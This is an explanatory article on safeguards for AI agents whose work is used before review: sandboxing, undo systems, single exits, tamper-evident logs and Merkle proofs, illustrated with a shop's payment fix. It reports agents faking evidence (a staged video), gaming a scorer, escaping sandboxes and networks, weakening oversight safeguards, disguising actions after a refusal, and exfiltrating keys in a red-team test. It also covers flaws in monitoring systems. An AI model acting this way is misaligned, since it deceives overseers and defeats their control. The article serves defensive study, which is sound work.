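# Precautions for AI work that is accepted first and checked later

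## What it means to accept an AI's work first and check it later

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. It reads files, runs programs and uses the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hours, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Many people now start an agent on a job, turn to something else, and use the result before anyone has fully checked it. Researchers and companies have proposed several precautions for working this way, but they disagree about which can be relied on most.

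The model is only one part of an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes four parts: the model; the harness, which is the software that feeds the model information, offers it tools and handles its passwords; the environment in which it acts; and the person or institution that delegates the authority. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. For a checker's purposes, a model that can read a copy of a customer database is a different agent from the same model with write access to the live database.

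An unattended run is a stretch of work that an agent does with no person watching each step. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the user hands over a task and some background, then supplies nothing more until the report arrives, while the agent keeps taking in new material from outside. Programmers do something similar every day. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which it works without asking a person to approve each step. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic made this mode the default on most plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic staff told Willison that inside the company "almost every single person uses auto mode".

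The returned output is what the agent hands back at the end of a run, such as code, a report, a proof, or a changed file or database. A deferred check is one that someone makes after people have accepted the output or after an action has taken effect. A review that holds the work back until it passes is not deferred, however late it happens.

In an invented example, a shop's payment software sometimes charges customers twice. One evening the shop's only developer asks an agent to find and fix the fault, gives it the code, the tests and a connection to a database, and goes home. By morning the agent has returned a code change, test results and a written summary that includes a cause and a claim that the fix works. The developer skims the summary, installs the change before the shop gets busy, and plans to read the code on Friday. That reading is the deferred check, and until then every sale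 runs through code that no person has examined.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did something similar in public when it released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, including formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others the next day, and made further fixes later in the month. It withdrew the three after a sign error undermined an argument. The late check caught the error, but other results already depended on that argument and were undermined too.

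### Four things a checker can examine

On Friday the developer could read the code change or run fresh tests on it. The developer could also read the transcript of the run, which records what the agent read, what it reasoned, which tools it called and what they returned. Other options are to inspect the state of the systems the agent touched, such as the payment database, the settings and any files it left behind, and to read the agent's own account of what it did, which here is the written summary.

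Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents during development, distinguishes what an agent says it did from the actual outcome. An agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, in the guide's refund example, the test checks whether the shop's records show the refund as processed, and also grades how the agent treated the customer.

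A reviewer who checks only the output, the transcript or the state of the systems can miss problems. The code change can be flawless even if the agent also altered a setting that nobody asked it to touch. The current state of the systems will not show that the agent read a file of card numbers without changing it. The transcript should show both actions, but it is long, and the model being checked also wrote the reasoning in it.

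Record and output can also come apart in less obvious ways. Liu and colleagues ran agents in matched pairs that differed in one fact about the user, and scored how far each pair diverged in the expected direction, with 1 for complete separation. Across 110 pairs the final recommendations scored 0.83 and the agents' search and reading requests only 0.15. Someone who had seen just the requests would hardly have guessed the advice. (AI models did the scoring, and could settle only 63% of the pairs for recommendations and 79% for requests.)

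The agent's own account is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because the agent can report a booking it never made, while a reservation in the database requires an actual booking. If the agent has misunderstood the payment fault, its summary will repeat the misunderstanding, probably in fluent and confident prose. Zhu and Cai therefore call results "verifiable" only if people can check them with evidence outside the model's own narrative. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, builds the same rule into a workflow. An agent's report that it has finished can move a job only to "outcome ready", and completing the job requires independently observed evidence.

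Jarmak also reports how wide the gap can be. In 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models, one model submitted work in all its trials, but an outside test found that it had solved the task in 44% of them. This figure is for one model singled out of the four, so the rate may not be typical.

It isn't always obvious what belongs to the agent's account. If the developer in the shop reruns the tests on a clean machine, the results are a check of the output. If the harness captured the results as the test program printed them, they are part of the transcript. If the agent typed them into its summary, they are part of its account and deserve no more belief than the rest of it.

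In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes making roughly this mistake in 2025. Luu had asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to find which past change had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video and got a convincing one, in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had staged the video in an artificial browser environment designed to produce the failure. This is a single anecdote about an older model, and Luu adds that the agent's next answer was right and that the exercise still saved a lot of time. But a video that an agent both stages and records is not independent evidence for the agent's claim, and Luu discovered the staging only by redoing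 the work.

### Why the check comes late

Agents' runs are long, and there are more of them than people can read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. For October, The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of agent activity for each person. More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Agent hours probably overstate the reading involved, since an agent can spend an hour waiting for a program to finish, but nobody can watch all of this work as it happens.

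Jarmak writes that large organisations with code spread over many repositories were short of review capacity before agents began proposing changes, and that the full set of tests is often too slow to run on every change.

Delaying work to check it can also do harm, which weakens the case for checking everything first. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. People who value agents that highly will not want to leave finished work in a queue. The shop has a stronger reason not to wait, because its customers keep paying twice while the fix waits for review.

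All this matters more because returned work is not reliably right. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), measured how often agents finish tasks set by the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The kind of work made a larger difference than the length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of jobs writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

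The remaining 54% in the first figure includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so it is not a measure of faulty work. OpenAI's September report found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. In that report, an AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not measure the models alone.

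Still, nobody steps in during an unattended run. On these figures, someone who accepted every such result unread would accept a good deal of unfinished or wrong work. The completion rates don't show how often an agent presents a failed run as finished, which would be the most useful figure for deferred checking. If the agent admits the failure, the shop loses a night, but if it gives a confident summary instead, the shop has to deal with whatever goes wrong before Friday.

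One good night of work is also weak evidence that the next will be good. In an example from Anthropic's testing guide, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42).

### Three kinds of fault

In March 2026 Anthropic listed four reasons why Claude Code might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's aim was to block the action whatever the cause. A person who checks afterwards needs to know how a fault will show up in the evidence, and for that purpose it helps to separate honest error, overreach and deliberate concealment. (An attacker's planted instructions can produce behaviour that looks like overreach or like concealment.)

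An honest error is a mistake that the agent does nothing to hide. For example, it might mistake the live database for a test copy, or break refunds while fixing double charges. A good independent test can find the broken refunds, and anyone who reads far enough into the transcript will usually see the mistake.

Overreach means pursuing the assigned task by steps that nobody authorised. For example, an agent without access to the payment records might use an administrator's password it found in a file. The resulting fix may be perfect, in which case checking the code alone will find nothing wrong. Limiting access can prevent overreach, and reading the transcript can reveal it. The boundary is blurry, though, because instructions seldom list everything they forbid. Anthropic's testing guide mentions a trial in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a policy while booking a flight.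 The model failed the test as written, although it had found the user a better solution.

Concealment covers steps that serve to make a checker believe something false, such as altering the tests so that broken code passes. Luu's staged video is another example. Such behaviour is called "deliberate" because a fake environment, for instance, has no use except to convince someone; the word implies nothing about what, if anything, the model experiences. Concealment is the hardest kind of fault to handle afterwards because it makes the evidence unreliable, so the checker has to rely on evidence that the agent could not have influenced.

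It is still unclear how common concealment is. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not then see misaligned models in practice. That reassurance looks dated after later events at OpenAI, although Anthropic was describing its own models. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the computing service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, the company disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The acts alone do not show whether the agents were overreaching or concealing. An agent that weakens a safeguard is overreaching if it does so because the safeguard is in the way of its task, and concealing if it does so to escape notice.

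### Five views about what to rely on

Some people would rely mainly on confinement, because an agent that can reach very little can do little damage even if the run goes badly. Others would rely mainly on a complete record of the run, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened and fix it. Others care about the result and hardly at all about where it came from, provided that the work passes an independent check of what it must do. Advocates of staged trust would treat an agent more like a new employee and give it more freedom as evidence of good work accumulates. Supporters of action gates would let most work proceed but hold back particular actions, such as refunding a thousand customers, until they pass a check.

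Most organisations combine these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a layered defence of model alignment, sandboxed environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Zhu and Cai likewise want agents to be given more scope only where there is evidence for several things together, including bounded authority, failure detection and safe recovery.

People disagree about which precaution to rely on most when time and money are short, as they are in the shop. A developer who relies mainly on confinement spends the afternoon building a copy of the database with no live payments in it, and can then read less of the agent's work the next morning. A developer who relies mainly on checking the result may give the agent wider access and spend the afternoon writing tests, hidden from the agent, for refunds and double charges. Doing both properly takes two afternoons, and the fault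 keeps charging customers twice in the meantime.

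## The case for confining the agent while it works

Suppose the developer spends the afternoon confining the agent. The agent then works overnight in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can read, change and connect to. It has copies of the code and the database but cannot reach the shop's live systems. If it deletes every record, the developer discards the copy in the morning and starts again. If the developer is ill and can't check the work until Friday, the delay does no harm, because the agent has changed nothing outside the sandbox.

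Confinement also caps the damage an agent can do, even when no one knows whether it misread its instructions, overreached or set out to deceive. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with every system people let agents use.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the keys of a cloud account to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter for suspicious instructions had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on access to files and network connections would have prevented this.

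### The layers of a sandbox

The first layer of confinement separates the agent's programs from the computer they run on. Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls files, memory and devices for all the others. A container is a group of programs that the kernel allows to see only part of the machine. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a design for an agent sandbox, points out that containers on one machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. According to *SideKernel* (2026), a hostile agent in a small virtual machine cannot reach the host's kernel directly and would first have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

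Small virtual machines start in a few hundred milliseconds. *Tide* (2026) reports that companies hosting agents for many customers now give each agent its own, because a shared kernel doesn't separate customers well enough. Another option is a hardened container, in which a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles requests before they reach the real one. *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that, for AI agents deployed in healthcare, this added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made reading files 20% to 40% slower. The delay hardly mattered, because the agent spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each reply from its model. For the shop, strong isolation would slow the agent little more than weak isolation, though someone has to set it up.

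Confining only some of the agent's tools is much less useful than confining them all. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox works only if all the relevant effects pass through it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for instance, covers the commands the agent runs but not its file-editing tools and add-ons, which run directly on the user's computer. In its documentation, Anthropic calls this insufficient for fully unattended runs and recommends confining the whole program.

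The shop's agent needs permission to change the payment code, but it doesn't need access to the tax records. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, lets the user open a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deleting. Write permission needs more care than it seems to, because some files contain settings that other programs use later. An agent that can change Claude Code's settings could add commands that run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opens the program. Anthropic therefore advises users to protect those files and, after an unattended run, to review any other files the agent could have changed.

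Outbound network rules are usually a list of approved addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why an agent needs both file limits and network limits. Without network limits, it can send out any secret it can read, and without file limits, it can tamper with whatever keeps it off the network. Ghosh's strict design gives the virtual machine no network card and routes every connection through a program on the host. A request for an unlisted address waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. At three in the morning nobody is at the shop to approve it, so the agent has to work without that connection.

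The agent may also need credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. It is safest if the agent can use them without ever holding them. In Ghosh's design, the agent sees only a placeholder, and the program on the host swaps in the real key when a request is going to the service that the key belongs to. The web version of Claude Code similarly keeps the user's code-hosting credential outside the sandbox, and it checks that the agent sends code only to its assigned branch, or separate line of changes. Credentials should also give narrow access and expire quickly. The shop's developer could issue one that opens only the test database and expires at six in the morning, so a leaked copy would be useless after that.

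Of these layers, the separate copy of the data helps the shop most, because it makes a mistaken deletion harmless. The developer should still replace the customers' names and card numbers, since any files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another provider, even when it works in a sandbox. But a cleaned copy is less like the real data. If the double charges happen only when the bank's reply arrives late, and the copy contains no late replies, the agent may never see the fault it is supposed to fix.

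### Undoing what the agent did

A snapshot is a saved state of the sandbox that someone can return to. Programmers already keep a history of their code, but that history covers only part of what an agent changes. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that an agent may also install packages, fill databases, edit settings and start services. Restoring only the files can even make matters worse, because a program that is already running keeps using the newer version in its memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) puts the time for a snapshot at 10 to 100 milliseconds for the files and 0.2 to 2 seconds for a whole small virtual machine. At that speed, the developer can take many snapshots in one night.

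Changes to a system outside the sandbox are harder to reverse. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that undoes local and remote changes together. When the agent changes a remote database, the system first copies the affected rows, then makes the change and records which rows it changed or added. All three steps run in a single transaction, so either all of them happen or none do. To undo the work, the system goes backwards through its records, restoring old values and deleting new rows. It refuses any request that it cannot reverse. In tests on system and database administration, this made tasks take 1% to 3% longer.

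The prototype handles only database commands, and its guarantee depends on nobody else changing the same data. Customers change a live payment database all night. If the agent alters an account at midnight and the customer buys something at 1 a.m., restoring the midnight value could erase the purchase.

Some actions cannot be undone. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, notes that restoring files cannot recall a request already sent. The shop can charge a customer again after a mistaken refund, but the customer will still see the refund and the new charge on a bank statement, and may receive an apology.

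### A single exit

The finished work has to leave the sandbox, and it is easier to inspect if it can leave in only one way. GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code, built its agent service this way. *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) describes an agent that can read a project but holds no passwords and cannot change it directly. The agent puts its proposed changes in a waiting area. Once it has stopped, ordinary programs check that each change is of a permitted kind, limit the number of changes, and remove secrets and unwanted links. A separate job with its own permissions then applies the remaining changes.

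Other designs work on files. *Sandlock* (2026) lets a user preview an agent's changes, then keep or discard them. Ghosh's system returns the work as a list of differences and decides on each file separately, with explicit consent for sensitive files. At the shop, the exit could admit changes to the payment code and its tests and reject everything else, including any change the agent had made to a security setting.

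But suppose the agent has fixed the double charges and, in doing so, broken refunds. The change is in the right file, is a reasonable size and contains no secrets, so it goes through. Agents can also do poor work without escaping their sandbox. In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), agents worked on research problems in fresh sandboxes and four times exploited a lenient scoring program. Only a check of the result itself can find such faults.

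The argument for checking late has a serious gap. The sandbox confined the agent, but once the developer installs the agent's code, that code runs outside the sandbox and handles every sale with the payment system's full access. Confinement limits the harm from waiting to examine what the agent did during the night, but not the harm from waiting once the shop is using the code.

### Every opening is a path out

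The agent may need to download a newer software package, read the bank's instructions on a web page, and use the bank's service for test payments. Anthropic's documentation warns that any outbound connection can leak whatever the agent can read, and a list of approved addresses does not remove the problem. Ghosh's system controls which services an agent talks to, but not what the agent sends them.

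Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to send a user's documents through that approved connection to someone else's account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. It now advises developers to treat approving an address as permission to do everything that anyone can do there. Anthropic responded by letting through only requests that carry the session's own credential. The shop could likewise approve only test charges on the bank's servers.

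Anthropic also found that the standard parts of its sandboxes had held, while the parts it wrote itself had failed, and it recommends caution with custom components. This advice is sensible, but off-the-shelf components can fail too. OpenAI ran a widely available package service inside its research network so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet. The service had internet access so it could fetch the packages, and in July 2026 agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get out of the network.

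### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

Before July, OpenAI ran its research agents' work in containers and controlled their network access separately, under rules that varied with the job. On 20 July it began requiring a small virtual machine for every job in that environment, and at first denied all outbound access. It blocked the package service and later removed it from the environment, according to OpenAI's August technical report. It also deleted the private links that jobs had used to reach its store of web pages.

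The longer-term design restores some connections. Jobs may contact a short list of approved destinations. High-risk jobs may reach only a service that supplies stored copies of web material, and only for particular kinds of work. The sandbox and the surrounding network enforce these high-risk limits separately. OpenAI has also added controls meant to stop a job, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing the limits on its own access.

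OpenAI uses several layers because "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". An agent that can find new flaws quickly should have to defeat several unrelated defences at once. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent has a one in a hundred chance of getting past each of two controls. If the controls are independent, its chance of getting past both is one in ten thousand. If both depend on the same service, a single flaw in that service may defeat both, which puts the chance back near one in a hundred. In July, the network rules blocked an agent that had already taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox, but the agent then got past them through the shared package service.

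The argument is sound within its limits, but independence between layers is hard to establish and easy to lose. OpenAI itself observes that gaps open by accident as people change a system, and it is building tools that use its own models to attack the boundaries regularly. So far it has described the design of its new layers but has not shown how they hold up under attack. The new controls have also delayed research. In late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that some research was slowly resuming under them while other work was waiting for further upgrades.

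### What confinement costs the user

A sandbox can save some users effort. Claude Code originally asked for permission at almost every step, and users approved about 93% of the requests, paying less attention as the requests piled up. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of requests by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside the boundary. This makes confinement convenient, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm it prevents.

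The best measurement of how much confinement hinders agents comes from *Permission Denied*, by Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026). They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. At the open level, agents had administrator rights and free use of files and the network. The middle level took away only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited network access to an approved list and let agents write to only a few folders.

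Under the strictest rules, every agent succeeded less often and cost more. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest loss and the largest increase in cost, apparently because it did extra work to succeed. Seven of the tasks, 7.9% of the set, could not be solved within the rules, so they would account for 7.9 points of the loss for an agent that had always solved them before. The researchers also found that some of the original tests rejected valid solutions under the strict rules, so the reported losses are slightly too high.

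Two of their comparisons suggest which restrictions lower the success rate most. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, working in Codex, succeeded in 71.9% of attempts at the open level, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% under the full restrictions. Grok 4.5, in its maker's own harness, scored 82.0%, 73.0% and 74.9% at the same three levels. Most of the drop appeared once administrator rights were removed, though the other restrictions alone might have made some of the same tasks fail. If that holds more widely, the shop should let its agent be an administrator inside a disposable virtual machine and strictly limit its network access. Anthropic does something like this with the web version of Claude Code, which has full access to its own isolated server.

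Davidovich and colleagues found that the restricted agents' extra failures were mostly runs that used up their time or finished with a wrong solution, rather than runs that stopped early. A developer who tightens the sandbox and checks the work later may therefore have to check the returned output more carefully.

Confinement can hinder people as well. The virtual machine that confined Claude Cowork kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

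### Agents that look for the gaps

Sceptics doubt that confinement will keep working. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, was one of the outside researchers who studied the July incident at OpenAI. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Developers can harden a sandbox, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they still want to get round the rules they will search hard for the remaining holes. On this view, the agents' motives need the most attention.

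Restricting an agent may even encourage it to probe its surroundings. OpenAI found that during training its models were especially likely to do this when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. A sandbox that makes a job impossible creates the same situation. An agent can also cross the boundary without a hostile aim, and Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task.

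The objection is strong when confinement is the only defence for the most capable agents, but much weaker when confinement is meant to limit ordinary error. An agent that mistakes the live database for the test copy isn't trying to escape, and if the sandbox has no route to the live database, the mistake does no harm, however good the agent is at finding software flaws. The shop's agent also differs from the models in July, which OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

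The developer can make the agent less likely to try to get around the sandbox by making it acceptable to stop. The agents in the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues did not know about the restrictions and saw only unexplained errors. Yan, who watched small models keep repeating a forbidden command, suggests telling the agent that it is in a sandbox, so that it treats a refusal as a limit and changes its plan. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. At the shop, the developer could add one line to the instructions telling the agent to stop if the job needs something outside the sandbox and to say what it needs. The developer might then arrive to find an unfinished fix and the name of a missing package, which takes a few minutes to approve.

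## The case for recording the run and reviewing it afterwards

An agent cannot do every job on a copy. Once the shop has fixed the double charges, it still has to refund the customers it charged twice through the live payment system. Suppose the developer gives the agent access to that system, lets it work all night without interruption, and has a separate program record everything it does. On Friday the developer can look up each refund, the charge that prompted it, and the agent's reasoning.

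A record is most valuable for faults that nobody predicted. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that confinement is not enough, because limits on an agent work only for failures that someone foresaw, and monitoring is meant to catch the rest. The developer might think to cap large refunds but not realise that the agent could pay one customer twice under two spellings of a name. Once someone discovers the first such case, the developer can search the record for others and correct them.

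The record can also reveal faults that don't show in the finished work. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was denied access to something, tried several ways round the refusal and disguised part of what it was doing. It then switched to an approach that obeyed the rules, so the result alone might have looked fine. OpenAI worked out from the transcript that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour. After it reworded them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

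People can also search old records again once they know what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

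Anthropic could not have done that search without stored transcripts. But it had held the evidence of the fourth incident for months without noticing it, and the search may have missed anything Claude tends to overlook, because Claude did the final reading.

### What to write down

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a companion report on agents, which lists auditability among its ten principles. Under this principle, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. The report recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their exact parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected. A useful record of the shop's refunds would hold the following:

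| What the record holds | What the developer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The request and any standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for this |
| The files, pages and messages the agent read, as they stood then | What the agent had to go on, and whether an attacker had planted instructions |
| Each tool call and its result | What the agent did and what came back |
| The permissions in force and who granted them | Whether the agent was allowed to do it |
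| The versions of the model, harness and tools | Which other runs might have the same fault |
| The agent's written reasoning | Why it acted, by its own account |

People often leave versions and permissions out of the record, but both matter in an investigation. If an update to the harness on Tuesday caused the wrong refunds, the developer needs to know which other runs used that update. Rerunning the job is a poor substitute for a record, because the model may choose different steps and the bank's web page may have changed.

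If the agent hands half the refunds to a second agent, the two agents' logs have to be linked. Bengio and colleagues assign that task to whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents. It may require little more than a shared job number on every entry.

Complete records are expensive for large organisations. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that the data sits with several companies that don't share it. They recommend recording less in general and monitoring risky work more heavily, much as network engineers may log one data packet in a thousand. Sampling is sensible for an agent that summarises meetings, but it would be a mistake for refunds, since the shop needs to find each wrong payment and a sample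 would miss most of them.

A full record also creates a privacy problem. If the agent opens a file of card numbers, the log will contain a second copy of them. Google's guidance, which Bengio and colleagues cite, treats logs as a target for attackers and calls for separate protection. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agent records that specifies from the start what is recorded, who may read it and how long it is kept.

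### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If the agent writes its own log, the log is only the agent's account of what it did. A separate program, preferably on another machine, should write the log as the agent's requests pass through it to the payment system. That program should accept new entries but refuse edits and deletions, and the agent should have no password to it.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that organisations should protect their recording systems as carefully as any other security-critical system. Rein thinks that current agents are still fairly bad at concealment, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. This helps investigators now, but it may not last. Rein also advises treating the transcript as untrusted input, including when displaying it. A transcript can contain text that misleads its reader, which is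 often another AI model.

METR looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR found one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. The exercise tested what agents could do in principle. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

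### A chain of three entries

Even if the agent has no access to the log, the people who run it could change an entry to hide their own mistake. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such changes. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change almost certainly gives a different one.

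In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

In a toy version that can be worked by hand, the agent sends refunds of £20, £35 and £50. The chain starts from an agreed number, here 11. Each new fingerprint is the last two digits of the number obtained by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7 and then adding the refund.

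1. For the £20 refund, 11 × 7 + 20 = 97, so the fingerprint is 97.
2. For the £35 refund, 97 × 7 + 35 = 714, so the fingerprint is 14.
3. For the £50 refund, 14 × 7 + 50 = 148, so the fingerprint is 48.

The logging program then sends a short note, "3 entries, 48", somewhere the log's keeper cannot alter it, such as the developer's phone.

If someone changes the second refund to £5, the calculation for that entry becomes 97 × 7 + 5 = 684, which gives 84 instead of the stored 14 and reveals the change. A more careful cheat would also replace the stored fingerprints, making the third 84 × 7 + 50 = 638, or 38. The altered chain would be consistent, but it would end in 38, while the developer's note has 48. Deleting the last refund would also leave a consistent chain, ending in 14, and again only the note would expose it. A hash chain with no outside copy of its latest fingerprint gives little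 protection against the person who keeps it.

The toy rule is too weak for real use. A cheat who also changed the third refund to £60 would get 84 × 7 + 60 = 648, and the chain would end in 48 again. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints and is designed to make finding a matching forgery impractical.

### Tree-shaped logs

To show the bank that the first refund belongs to a chain of a million entries, the shop would have to hand over all the later entries too. A tree-shaped log, or Merkle tree, avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs.

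If four refunds have fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the log combines *a* with *b* to make *ab*, and *c* with *d* to make *cd*. It then combines *ab* with *cd* to make the root, a single fingerprint for the whole log. The shop gives the root to the bank.

Later the bank asks for proof that the third refund was in the log. The shop supplies that entry together with *d* and *ab*. The bank calculates *c* from the entry, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with *cd*. If the result matches the root it already holds, the refund was in the log. This check, called an inclusion proof, needs two fingerprints for four entries, three for eight and 20 for about a million, because each extra level adds one fingerprint but doubles the number of entries. The bank learns nothing about the other customers except a few fingerprints.

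A consistency proof shows that nobody rewrote the old entries as the log grew. Suppose four more refunds arrive, and their combined fingerprint is *efgh*. The root of the larger log is the old root combined with *efgh*. The shop sends the bank *efgh* and the new root, and the bank combines *efgh* with the old root it kept. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. When the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the new one, the proof needs some extra fingerprints but stays short.

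A dishonest shop could still keep two logs, giving one root to the bank and another to the tax office. The bank and the tax office can catch this by comparing roots, or an outside witness can record each root as the shop issues it.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest opponent it can withstand. The agent's own account gets the lowest grade, 0. Logs under the provider's control get 1, because the provider can alter them but the agent cannot. Tree-shaped logs with outside witnesses get 2. Records that a program makes inside protected hardware get 3. The hardware attests to which program ran, which makes it much harder to invent an entry before the log takes its fingerprint. On this scale, the shop's separate log gets 1 until somebody outside the shop holds the root.

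### Unchanged, but perhaps incomplete or false

The proofs show that entries have not changed since the outsider received the root, but not that every action has an entry. If the agent sends a refund by a route that the logging program doesn't cover, the proofs will still be valid even though the refund is missing from the log.

The proofs also do not show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the agent's reasoning includes "the customer confirmed this by email" and there was no email, the log will preserve a false statement. Tool results deserve more trust than the agent's reasoning, but the agent may have influenced them too, as in Luu's staged video, so an intact record can still mislead an investigator.

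Ghanem and Al-Bander sum up the problem of missing entries as "Integrity is not coverage" and cite an example from a company that provides verification services. The company had stored fingerprints for 3,413 public web addresses, which it had visited 4,734 times. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its program might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the program stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. Each fingerprint was correct for the part that the program had read, so even the strongest protection against tampering would not have revealed that the rest was missing.

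Their remedy is to attach a statement of scope to every important record, covering whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why. For the shop, the statement might be "all refunds sent through the payment service between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., excluding refunds at the till". The developer can then compare the log with the bank's own list for the same hours. If the bank has 212 refunds and the log has 211, the log is missing an entry. This check takes a few minutes and uses evidence that the agent didn't write, so it is probably more useful to a small shop than a Merkle tree.

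### From millions of runs to a few people

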